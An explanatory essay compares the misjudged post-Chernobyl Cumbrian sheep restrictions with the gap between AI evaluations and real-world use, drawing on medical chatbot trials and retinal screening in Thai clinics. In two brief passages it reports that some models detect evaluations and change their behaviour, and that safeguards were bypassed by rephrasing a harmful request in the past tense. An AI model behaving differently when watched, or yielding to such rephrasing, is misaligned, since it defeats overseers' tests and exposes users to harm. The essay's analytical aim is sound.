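# The Cumbrian sheep farmers and AI evaluation: can people who use AI systems correct the safety models of those who build them?

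## The Cumbrian sheep restrictions and the testing of AI systems

The Cumbrian sheep restrictions were limits the British government put on the movement and slaughter of sheep in the hills of north-west England after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. Rain had washed radioactive caesium onto the upland pastures, and lambs that grazed there carried it in their meat. Ministers announced a three-week ban, but controls lasted 26 years on a few Cumbrian farms and several hundred in north Wales.

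The sociologist Brian Wynne made the case famous in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He argued that government scientists had misjudged the hills, overlooked what the farmers knew, and lost their trust as a result. Critics of AI companies now make a similar argument. They point out that a company tests a system on its own premises, then releases it into hospitals and schools whose staff, patients and pupils had no part in the testing.

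### From three weeks to 26 years

The remains of the Chernobyl cloud reached Britain on 2 May 1986, and thunderstorms over the next few days washed part of it onto high ground. On 6 May the Environment Secretary, Kenneth Baker, told the House of Commons that the government had already assessed the effects of the cloud and that none "presents a risk to health in the United Kingdom", according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament. Much of the worry that week concerned iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity in about eight days. Members also asked about caesium, and Baker agreed that the other substances would last much longer. The message was already muddled, because John Dunster, head of the government's radiation advisers, the National Radiological Protection Board, spoke of "tens of people" dying in Britain. According to official papers quoted in The Sunday Post's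 *Chernobyl disaster plunged Whitehall into chaos records show*, Baker and Dunster were relying on the same analysis, and Dunster had put a number on a risk that he too thought insignificant.

A week later, on 13 May, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (Bq/kg) of radiocaesium (caesium-134 and caesium-137 combined) in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the high open hills of the area. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second. The result did not fit the reassurance, because it exceeded the action level of 1,000 Bq/kg, above which the authorities keep meat off the market. These figures come from *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026). Nisbet is a radiation protection specialist who worked on alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s.

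The ministry then waited more than five weeks. The lambs were too young to sell, and early in June the ministry's position was that "no specific action is required at present" (Hansard, *Written Answers To Questions*, 1986). It changed its mind because new results showed that some lambs with high levels were already coming onto the market, according to Hansard for 27 June.

On 20 June the Minister of Agriculture, Michael Jopling, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in south-west Cumbria and parts of north Wales for 21 days. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that contamination levels "will diminish before the animals are marketed". In the House of Lords the same morning, his colleague Lord Belstead was a little more careful. Hansard records him saying that two cases had been found so far in Cumbria and three in Wales, and that he very much hoped 21 days would be the maximum.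 Wynne instead describes confident assurances that the ban would last only three weeks. Both accounts may be accurate, since Wynne was also describing what officials told farmers locally, but in Parliament ministers firmly forecast that levels would fall and presented the 21-day limit more as a hope.

Contamination levels did not fall as the scientists had expected. They had taken their expectation from lowland clay and applied it to acid peat. Hansard for 4 July shows that ministry staff were by then testing 100 to 200 lambs a week, out of some 400,000 in the restricted part of Cumbria. A new order on 24 July freed about 280 more holdings and kept the rest under restriction with no end date. Hansard records only that the areas would shrink once tests showed acceptable levels.

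A three-week ban in early summer would have cost the farmers little, because hardly any hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. But the open-ended ban ran into the selling season, when a hill farm earns most of its year's income and has to sell its lambs before the valley grass runs out. Wynne reports that farmers faced ruin, and that both the lambs and the breeding flocks were at risk of starvation.

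The government responded with a scheme called Mark and Release, which began on 18 August. A farmer who wanted to sell sheep gave the ministry at least five days' notice, gathered them and waited for an official to hold a radiation monitor against each animal. Sheep below the limit could go for slaughter. Those above it were marked with indelible paint. The farmer could then sell or move them, but nobody could slaughter them until their levels had come down on cleaner feed. The scheme kept contaminated meat out of the shops and let flocks leave the hills, but it also lowered the price of marked sheep. Wynne writes that many lowland farmers bought these sheep cheaply and sold them at a good profit once the caesium had gone.

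Around nine in ten of the restricted farms in England and Wales were free of controls by August 1990, but only a further 4 per cent were released over the next ten years. The remaining controls ended partly because the Food Standards Agency, which had taken them over, changed how it assessed the risk. Earlier policy had looked only at the caesium in each sheep. In 2010 and 2011 the agency surveyed the remaining flocks and estimated the radiation dose to people who ate a lot of the lamb. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, against a reference level of 1. Wearne (2012) told the agency's board in *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* that some sheep would still exceed 1,000 Bq/kg, but that eating them would pose no safety concern. The last controls ended on 1 June 2012.

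Sources differ on how many farms the restrictions affected. Wynne gives a figure of over four thousand in Britain, with about 500 of them in Cumbria at first and 150 within three months. Nisbet's text gives about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep, a fifth of the national flock, but her figures for the four nations add up to 9,792 farms. That total agrees with Wearne's 9,800 holdings and is probably the best number for June 1986. Some of the disagreement may come from what each writer counted and when. For example, only 150 of the roughly 280 holdings released on 24 July kept sheep.

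| Nation | Farms restricted, June 1986 (Nisbet) | Sheep restricted, June 1986 (Nisbet) | Farms still restricted, March 2012 (Wearne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1,670 | 867,000 | 8 |
| Wales | 5,100 | 2,000,000 | 327 |
| Scotland | 2,900 | 1,358,000 | none since 2010 |
| Northern Ireland | 122 | 53,000 | none since 2000 |

### The plant on the coast

The Cumbrian farms still under restriction after the autumn of 1986 lay in a crescent of hills close to Sellafield, a large complex that reprocessed spent nuclear fuel. It employed about five thousand people when Wynne was writing, among them relatives and neighbours of the hill farmers. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there caught fire and burned for days, and the smoke carried iodine and caesium over much the same hills. Nearby farmers had to pour away their milk for several weeks. The authorities were secretive about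 the fire, and according to Wynne the fuller extent of the cover-up came out only after 1987, during the Chernobyl restrictions.

Residents therefore knew of a possible source closer than Ukraine. Many asked whether the caesium had been in the hills for years and Chernobyl had only given someone a reason to look. A member of Parliament raised the possibility on 20 June, and Jopling replied that the ratio of the two caesium isotopes was typical of Chernobyl and had nothing to do with Sellafield. Farmers who wanted to test that answer asked for readings taken on the fells before 1986. Nisbet writes that there were none, because earlier monitoring had covered the coastal strip but not the uplands.

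### Wynne's study and the deficit model

Wynne held a doctorate in materials science before he moved into the sociology of science, according to Lancaster University's *Professor Brian Wynne*. He and his colleagues carried out more than 50 interviews, each lasting one to two hours, with affected farmers and farmers' wives, ministry officials, scientists and farmers' representatives. Peter and Jean Williams did most of the interviewing, and Wynne attended about a dozen of the interviews. The team went back to several people to see whether their views had shifted, and attended public meetings and livestock markets. Wynne published the results in a 1989 magazine article, in the 1992 paper, and in *May the sheep safely graze?*, a chapter in a 1996 book.

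Wynne argued that people judge what scientists tell them partly by their experience of the institutions the scientists speak for. A farmer who knew very little about isotopes could still reasonably doubt the ministry's third forecast because its first two had failed. Wynne was arguing against what he called the deficit model, which holds that the public distrusts science because it lacks information, and which implies that better explanation would remove the distrust.

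It is less clear who ever held the deficit model. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traces the name to a draft that Wynne wrote for a workshop in May 1988. Social scientists commonly attribute the model to a 1985 Royal Society report, but Nerlich found no clear endorsement of it there. A reader later pointed her to a passage that comes closer. She also notes that a 1989 survey overview in *Nature* tentatively reported that better-informed people tended to think better of science. That finding does not undermine Wynne's argument. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, wrote that his critique took for granted that people, including scientists, lack information. He rejected using that lack to explain why people oppose a particular policy.

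The Cumbrian study is narrower evidence than its reputation suggests. Wynne worked in one area, and more was at stake in Wales, which had three times as many restricted farms as England at the start and nearly all of those left at the end. The interviews took place after the forecasts had failed, so farmers already knew the outcome when they gave their opinion of the scientists. The 1992 paper quotes farmers at length, including one who says that most farmers blamed Sellafield, but Wynne does not report how many of the 50 interviewees held that or any other view, or how many were farmers. Nisbet's chapter provides little independent evidence on this point, because her account of the farmers' early grievances relies heavily on Wynne, with a few later interviews by the BBC.

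*Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that seemed to take Wynne's study as its model, remarked that the researchers had interviewed local people after a problem had arisen, and it called the results "hardly surprising". The complaint has some force against Wynne's study too. A case that became famous because the experts were wrong can show in detail how such an error happens, but it provides almost no evidence of how often experts make one.

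### Who tests an AI model, and who lives with it

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks by operating other programs. The organisation that builds the model, called the developer, tests it before release in a process called evaluation. Some staff test the model on questions with known answers or give it tasks in a simulated computer system. Others try to persuade it to do things it should refuse, such as helping someone build a weapon. Developers often let outsiders test the model too, including government institutes and specialist firms, usually on terms the developer sets. If the results are bad enough, the developer retrains the model, adds filters around it or holds back its release.

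This work produces what may be called a safety model. It consists of the developer's working account of how its system will behave, what harm could follow and what prevents that harm, together with the tests behind that account. (It is a set of beliefs and evidence, not the AI model itself.) The British government had something similar in June 1986. Its scientists expected the caesium in the lambs to fall within weeks, and a short ban was meant to keep meat above 1,000 Bq/kg from reaching consumers. They based this account on a modest number of samples and some earlier research on soils.

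Suppose that, after a model's release, a housing charity uses it to sort requests for help by urgency. The charity is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to its own records and perhaps tries it on some old cases. Its caseworkers are the users. Applicants for housing help are the affected community, the people the deployed system acts on, and they may never learn that a model ranked them. The developer probably did not test the model for this charity, its forms or its applicants, and could hardly have done so for every possible customer.

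Specialists accept that there is an evaluation gap, a difference between what tests before release show and what happens in use. The main reference is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), to which more than a hundred experts contributed. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, summarises one of the report's conclusions, that current techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance, either because test scores are inflated or because the test setting differs materially from the world outside. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often keep control of key information, which leaves a deployer with little to check its own experience against. Some models can also now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour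 accordingly, according to the report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The Cumbrian case has no parallel to this, because peat holds caesium in the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

A Cumbrian hill farmer was also both operator and affected party, whereas AI usually splits these roles between different people. The farmer ran the flock to which the ministry's rules applied, saw every day how the sheep and the grass responded, and lost money when the advice was bad. The health risk lay mostly with the people who bought the lamb. In the housing charity, the caseworker sees the model's rankings, but the applicant is the one who goes without a home when a ranking is wrong. The applicant doesn't see the ranking or know how anyone else fared. A manager may notice a pattern in the complaints, but the developer, perhaps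 in another country, may not hear about any of this.

So it is uncertain whether anyone along that chain has the farmers' knowledge or the farmers' reasons to speak up. Can the people who use AI systems, or who live with the results, correct the safety models of those who build them? When they can, does the correction apply outside the setting where they learned it?

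## Why correct results failed where they were applied

The ministry's three-week forecast combined a finding about sheep with a finding about soil. Lambs lose caesium quickly, and Nisbet reports that the level in their meat halves in about 12 days. In the soils scientists knew best, caesium stops reaching the grass soon after it lands. The ministry therefore expected lambs to eat contaminated grass only briefly in May and then lose the caesium. Both findings were correct, but the soil finding came from lowland clay, and the lambs were grazing on peat.

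### Clay and peat

On clay soil, rain washes caesium off the grass into the ground, where it sticks to clay particles. Roots cannot easily absorb it, so the new grass grows nearly clean. Wynne describes this as contamination on a "one-pass basis", because the lambs eat the caesium once, off the leaves, and little of it gets back into the grass.

The upland soils are acidic, with little clay and a lot of partly rotted plant matter, and caesium stays mobile in them. Roots take it up into new grass, and sheep eat the grass and excrete caesium back onto the pasture. According to Wynne, scientists who studied peat before 1986 had measured how it erodes and how deep substances wash down into it, but not whether caesium in it stays available to plants.

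*Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident* (Bell and Shaw, 2005) supports the main part of this account. Early measurements on lowland farms suggested that the problem was shrinking fast, partly because the iodine was decaying and partly because clay was binding the caesium. Bell and Shaw add that the chemistry took years to work out. Researchers at first attributed the caesium's mobility in upland soil mainly to the shortage of clay, and only later came to think that the soil's very high organic content also mattered a great deal.

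Forecasts made after the first mistake could also be wrong. In 2000 British and Dutch scientists reported in *Nature* that caesium in vegetation, water and young fish was by then taking 6 to 30 years to halve, compared with 1 to 4 years just after the accident. edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected* summarises their explanation, which was that soil can release caesium it has already bound. A forecast based on the rate of decline in the late 1980s would therefore have been too optimistic, even if the measurements had been taken in exactly the right place.

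### The three-week sum

If a lamb takes in no more caesium, its level halves every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 Bq/kg, the level the ministry had found in May, reaches the limit of 1,000 Bq/kg in 12 × log₂(1.5) days, or almost exactly a week. Three weeks is 1.75 half-lives, long enough for any lamb that starts below about 3,360 Bq/kg to fall to the limit. The arithmetic behind the three-week ban was therefore correct and left a comfortable margin.

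The arithmetic leaves out what the lamb goes on eating. With that included, the level C changes each day according to

dC/dt = I − kC

where I is the caesium that a day's grazing adds to each kilogram of meat, and k is the fraction the lamb loses each day, ln 2/12 or about 0.058. The level settles at I/k, where gain and loss balance. A lamb at 1,500 Bq/kg loses about 87 Bq/kg a day. If the grass puts back 87 a day, dC/dt is zero, and the lamb stays at 1,500 for as long as the pasture stays the same. A clean lamb put on that pasture would climb towards 1,500.

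The table shows how contamination changes in a lamb that starts at 1,500 Bq/kg on each of four pastures, with values rounded to the nearest ten. The figures are only illustrative, because real lambs grow and real grass varies from week to week.

| Level the pasture can sustain in a lamb (Bq/kg) | After 7 days | After 21 days | After 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no further intake) | 1,000 | 450 | 50 |
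| 750 | 1,250 | 970 | 770 |
| 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,290 | 1,210 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The forecast could have come true even if some intake had continued. By the same equation, a lamb at 1,500 would have dropped below the limit within three weeks on any pasture that could sustain a level of no more than about 790 in the animal. The scientists could therefore have been quite wrong about the soil and still right about the ban, but on the worst fells their error was too large for that.

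*A comparison of caesium 137 and 134 activity in sheep* (Howard, Beresford and colleagues, 1987) came close to testing the equation in the field by comparing lambs left on contaminated upland with lambs moved to a lowland site. Between the end of July and the middle of September, the upland lambs lost very little caesium. The lowland lambs lost it rapidly, with an initial half-life of 10 days, slightly shorter than the 12 days in the sum above. So the equation had the excretion rate right but wrongly assumed that the sheep would take in no more caesium. *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem* (Howard and Beresford, 1989) reported the same pattern on a working farm in west Cumbria, where levels fell once the sheep came down on to enclosed land.

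The comparison also showed that another lowland figure did not apply on the fells. Radiation scientists predict the caesium in lamb from the caesium in grass using a transfer coefficient, which is the level in the meat divided by the amount the animal eats each day. Howard and colleagues measured 0.79 days per kilogram, six times the earlier estimate from lowland studies. At 0.79, a lamb that eats 1,900 Bq a day settles at about 1,500 Bq/kg. The lowland coefficient would have predicted about 250 Bq/kg for the same lamb. Someone who had measured the fell grass correctly but used the lowland coefficient could still have forecast far too little caesium in the meat.

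According to Nisbet, hill farmers normally fatten their lambs on better, lower-lying grass for about three weeks before slaughter, and the ministry's calculation would have worked for those lambs. But the farms did not have enough of that grass to hold whole flocks.

The ministry's own results already gave it some reason to measure the fell grass again before forecasting an end to the problem. The ban came 38 days after the May reading. With no fresh intake, a lamb at 1,500 would have fallen below 170 in that time, yet the ministry was still finding lambs with high levels. The comparison is rough, because these were not the same lambs and sheep would have gone on eating caesium off the leaves for some time after the rain.

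### External validity and the evaluation gap

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. The caesium excretion rate held on both hill and lowland farms, but the finding that soil binds caesium held only on clay, not on peat.

An AI developer relies on external validity whenever it uses a test score to predict how its system will behave with customers. Bengio and colleagues trace the evaluation gap to three weaknesses in present testing. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, do not measure what they appear to measure. A model can often reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Even a sound score does not reliably predict behaviour in use. Before people start using a system, no one can list every way it might fail. For example, researchers have got past a model's safeguards just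 by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

A benchmark that a model can pass by shortcuts is a bad test. It gives the wrong answer even in the developer's own lab, as a badly calibrated radiation monitor would have done in a ministry laboratory, and the developer can fix it there. The Cumbrian error was different because no improvement to the experiments on clay would have revealed what happens in peat.

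Some cases are hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues cite research on models that developers had adjusted to sound warmer as evidence that benchmark scores do not predict how models behave in use. These models made errors such as unsafe medical advice or support for conspiracy theories 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while scoring about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. But a developer could have found many of those errors in its own tests by asking different questions. In another of their examples, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in some of more than 300,000 real medical conversations. This example is closer to the sheep case because it depends on what patients actually typed.

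### Medical advice with a person in the loop

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, led from Oxford, on whether language models (general-purpose models that work mainly with text) help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, covering conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five levels ranged from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

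Between August and October 2024 the team recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each person received one or two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. People in three of the groups consulted OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The team collected 600 answers from each group. It also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, without any participants.

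| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition, talking with a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models did far worse than the models had done alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users.

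Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out part of what the model needed, though seven of those 16 people added more later. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and left users to choose among them. Users chose only slightly better than chance, with 38.7 per cent of the conditions in their final answers correct. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

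Tests without human participants would not have predicted how poorly people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent. The team then replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as real people, and did well on different scenarios.

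These results combine two different failures. On the level of care, the models alone were right only 56.3 per cent of the time on average, so much of the failure was ordinary weak performance that didn't depend on the public's involvement. For Llama 3, the further drop with users was small enough to be chance. The naming of conditions is much more like Cumbria, because accuracy was nearly perfect when the models worked alone but fell to about a third when people used them. Anyone who took the near-perfect figure as a forecast was assuming that the model would receive all the relevant details and that the reader would know which part of the reply to act on.

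The participants read about symptoms they did not have. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully, or they might panic, and the experiment cannot show which. The models were also old. GPT-4o had been on the market for about 21 months when the paper appeared in February 2026. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched more than 11,000 medical papers for *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* and found that the median randomised trial also studied a model released 21 months earlier. They blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, though they base that conclusion on a subgroup of only 22 trials. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the 34.5 per cent should not be quoted as a figure for current ones. Bean and colleagues left open whether better models would improve users' results or just widen the gap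 between what the models can do alone and what users achieve with them.

Artificial tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that advises people how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reported that the service sometimes recommended less urgent care than a case required. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios, presented both with exam-style instructions and as messages a patient might write. Part of the measured failure came from the exam format. This was only a partial replication and used written messages instead of real patients, so it does not show how real people would fare with these models.

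### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

An older case involves a narrower kind of AI that only reads photographs of the retina. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually cause blindness. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's system could give one in under ten minutes and was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory.

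Google had also tested the system on Thai patients. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. All the photographs were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge, so the test showed how well the system graded clear photographs but not how often Thai clinics would produce them.

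For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to see how the system worked in practice. Google had designed it to reject any picture below a set quality, as a precaution. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and MIT Technology Review reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought the eyes in those pictures looked healthy and the trips were unnecessary. Slow internet connections also delayed results in several clinics.

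The researchers changed the procedure during the trial. Beede writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' records, so a poor photograph no longer led automatically to a referral.

The accuracy result held up. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, in which the system was 94.7 per cent accurate for sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4 per cent of those cases, against 84.8 per cent for the specialists who checked the same images. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it caught 97 per cent of severe cases in routine use at 45 sites. In October 2024 Google announced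 that it was licensing the system to partners in Thailand and India. The target of its 2025 agreement with Perceptra, its Thai partner, is about a million screenings over ten years.

Unreadable photographs remained common. About 13 per cent of the patients in the Indian sample had no gradable picture. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of eye-screening systems in use, found rates between 3 and 24 per cent in several studies. In another study, the AI rejected 36 per cent of images, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16 per cent. So the problem is due partly to the clinic's lighting and partly to how strict the developer has made the system.

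Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that the nurses and patients could have prevented these oversights if Google had involved them earlier. They certainly knew about the light and the internet connection, but they could not have known how blurred a picture had to be before the system rejected it. Google knew that threshold, but not how many of the clinic's pictures would fail it. To find out, someone had to test the system in the clinic, if only for a day, and count the rejections.

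### When the comparison holds

A failed forecast is like the Cumbrian one only if the original result was right where researchers obtained it. The result must also have depended on an unstated feature of that setting that was missing where the result was applied, such as clay in the soil, a complete account of the symptoms or a clear photograph. Finally, someone must have been able to check for that feature at a reasonable cost before relying on the result. In Cumbria, this meant sampling the fell grass more than once during the five weeks the ministry waited. The Oxford team paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more.

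The need to check the soil was less obvious at the time than it seems now. A hill farm differs from a lowland one in its height, rainfall, breed of sheep, grasses and fences as well as its soil, and nobody could have tested the effect of every difference. We know that soil was the one to check because we know what happened. A hospital or housing charity that adopts an AI system has the same difficulty knowing in advance which differences to check.

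Bell and Shaw want scientists to understand how substances move through different ecosystems before they predict what a large release will do. A chemist who knows that clay binds caesium knows to ask how much clay the soil contains, and does not need to test every hillside. AI developers are much less able to work this way. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads a model to a particular output, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Developers therefore have little theory for predicting which features of a clinic or an office will matter, and they depend more heavily on trying the system where people will use it and on people who already know what is unusual about the place.

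## What the farmers knew and whether it was expertise

On some matters the Cumbrian farmers did know better than the scientists and nobody listened, and much of the case's fame comes from that idea. A hill farmer finds out within days whether the sheep are thriving and whether the grass will last. But nobody can see or smell caesium, and Wynne writes that scientists had done little or no monitoring on the high fells before 1986. The farmers therefore had no way to learn how caesium behaved there, and their claims about it were less reliable than their claims about sheep.

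### Sheep and grass

In the summer of 1986, officials advised farmers to keep their lambs a little longer on the valley pastures, where the grass was cleaner, until the caesium in the animals fell. The biology was sound, but one farmer said the valley grass would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another explained to Wynne's team that a farm sells its lambs in batches. Once the first twenty have gone, the next twenty have more to eat and fatten faster. If the farmer keeps them all, none fatten properly, and the damage carries over into the next year's lambs. He said the ministry's people "just couldn't grasp that".

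An official also told farmers that caesium levels would drop once the sheep were eating bought-in feed, and mentioned straw. A farmer who heard this said he had never known a sheep even look at straw as fodder. The story rests on one man's memory, and the official was right that clean feed would lower the caesium. But the remark badly damaged the officials' credibility among the farmers, because it suggested that the people giving the advice had never fed a sheep.

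The farmers also knew where their sheep grazed. The open fells have no fences between farms, and contamination varied over short distances, even within one farm. Knowing which part of the hill a sheep had been grazing therefore helped in interpreting its reading. According to Wynne, scientists monitored the sheep without considering where they had grazed, and used figures that averaged over ground the farmers knew to be varied.

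Some of what the farmers learned came from watching the scientists. One farmer said the monitoring team once tested 500 sheep between half past ten and about six, which is less than a minute for each. The official had to hold the counter against the animal's backside, "and sheep do jump about a bit". On another day 13 or 14 sheep failed, but only three of them failed again when the official retested them. The farmer concluded, with good reason, that the readings were less reliable than the ministry's public statements implied. He did not mention that retesting only the failures will also lower the count if readings vary at all, because a sheep that has passed by mistake never gets a second reading.

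### The bentonite trial

The farmers' most famous objection concerned an experiment with bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. The fell lacked clay, and scientists hoped that spreading bentonite on contaminated pasture would keep the caesium out of the sheep. They spread different concentrations on plots of fellside and left some plots untreated as controls. They then fenced sheep into the plots and measured the animals' caesium levels at intervals.

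The farmers told the scientists that fencing in the sheep would spoil the experiments. Fell sheep are used to roaming open ground, and the farmers expected penned ones to "waste", or lose condition. The scientists went ahead anyway. Wynne writes that they later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

However, Wynne reports in a note at the end of his paper that the scientists did publish results, in the *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity* in 1989, and acknowledged that the sheep had lost weight. They suggested that the bentonite might be the cause and, according to Wynne, did not consider the fences. He cites no document or scientist for his account of why the work stopped. So the farmers correctly predicted what would happen to the sheep, but it is less certain that they were right about the cause.

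The control sheep could have helped to settle this, because they were also fenced in, but on grass with no bentonite. If they lost as much weight as the treated sheep, the fences were probably to blame. If only the treated sheep lost weight, the cause was probably the bentonite. Wynne does not report the control sheep's weights. A third group, left on the open fell and weighed on the same days, would have tested the farmers' claim directly.

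Weight loss also would not necessarily have ruined the experiment. Because every plot was fenced, the scientists could still compare sheep on treated and untreated grass and learn whether bentonite reduced the caesium in the sheep. But they could not have learned how much it would help on a working fell, where healthy sheep wander on and off the treated ground. The farmers' objection was mainly about external validity, and they were best placed to raise it because they knew how fell sheep normally live.

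### Where the caesium came from

Many farmers thought much of the caesium had come from the Sellafield nuclear plant and had been in the hills for years. One farmer told Wynne's team that on a winter's day anyone could see steam from the cooling towers drift up and meet the fells just below the tops, exactly where the worst contamination was. Others remembered the 1957 fire and the secrecy that followed it.

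The farmers could also point to a discrepancy between two of the scientists' maps. One, based on plants collected in June and July 1986, showed remarkably high levels of caesium in west Cumbria. The other, which combined rainfall records with the path of the Chernobyl cloud, did not quite match it. Older caesium from Sellafield would show up in the plants but not in a calculation from rainfall, so the mismatch was consistent with the farmers' suspicion. But it also had a simpler possible explanation, which is that mist and low cloud can leave radioactive material directly on a hillside, as scientists recognised at the time, and a calculation based on rain could have missed it.

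The ministry's evidence against a local source was the ratio of two forms of caesium that nuclear fuel produces together. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, and caesium-134 has one of about two years, though Wynne gives it as less than one. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 therefore rises with age, and scientists can use it to estimate roughly how old the caesium is. In fresh Chernobyl fallout the ratio was about two to one. In caesium from Sellafield, which usually stored its fuel for several years before reprocessing, it was about ten to one.

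Starting from two to one, the ratio after t years is

R = 2 × 2^(t/2.06 − t/30.1)

so it doubles about every 2.2 years. The table assumes that all the caesium started at the Chernobyl ratio, which is a simplification, because fuels differ.

| Age of the caesium | Ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 |
|---|---|
| New | 2 to 1 |
| 2 years | 3.7 to 1 |
| 5 years | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 years | 46 to 1 |
| 29 years (the 1957 fire, measured in 1986) | about 18,000 to 1 |

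Five years in storage gives almost exactly the Sellafield figure. Wynne also gives a ratio of about ten to one for caesium from the 1957 fire, but by 1986 practically no caesium-134 would have been left from the fire or from the nuclear weapons tests of the 1950s.

The ratio easily separates pure Chernobyl caesium from pure older caesium, but the hills held a mixture. A ratio of four to one could mean that half the caesium-137 in a sample came from Chernobyl and half from the 1957 fire or the weapons tests. It could also mean that three-eighths came from Chernobyl and the rest from more recent Sellafield discharges. Scientists therefore had to assume what the other source was to work out the shares. The ratio could not separate the fire from weapons fallout at all.

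For at least the first year, scientists told public meetings that the ratio ruled out Sellafield as the source. According to Wynne, who cites evidence given to a House of Commons committee in 1988, they later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had observed came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers were therefore right if they said that some of the caesium was there before Chernobyl, but wrong if they said that none of it came from Chernobyl. The figure gives no separate share for Sellafield, so it does not show how far the plant was to blame.

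It also doesn't show where the caesium in the lambs came from. The lambs of June 1986 had been eating fresh fallout off the leaves, so Jopling may have been right to tell Parliament that month that their caesium had the Chernobyl ratio. If the same split did hold in the lambs, one at 1,500 Bq/kg would have carried 750 from Chernobyl and 750 from older sources, and neither alone would have taken it over the limit of 1,000.

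The farmers had little to gain from blaming Sellafield. Decades of contamination would have hurt the reputation of their lamb more than a recent accident abroad, and many had relatives or neighbours who worked at the plant. Most kept their suspicions out of media interviews. These facts count against the idea that the suspicions were self-serving, though they don't show that the suspicions were correct.

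### Who expected it to last

Wynne's 1992 paper doesn't support the claim, made in some recent writing on AI, that the farmers knew from the start that the contamination would last for years. None of the farmers he quotes made such a forecast. Many of them seem to have expected the opposite, since they took the official advice to hold on to their lambs until levels fell. Some then lost compensation because they had not sold within the set period. A farmer who expected years of restrictions would have had good reason to sell at once.

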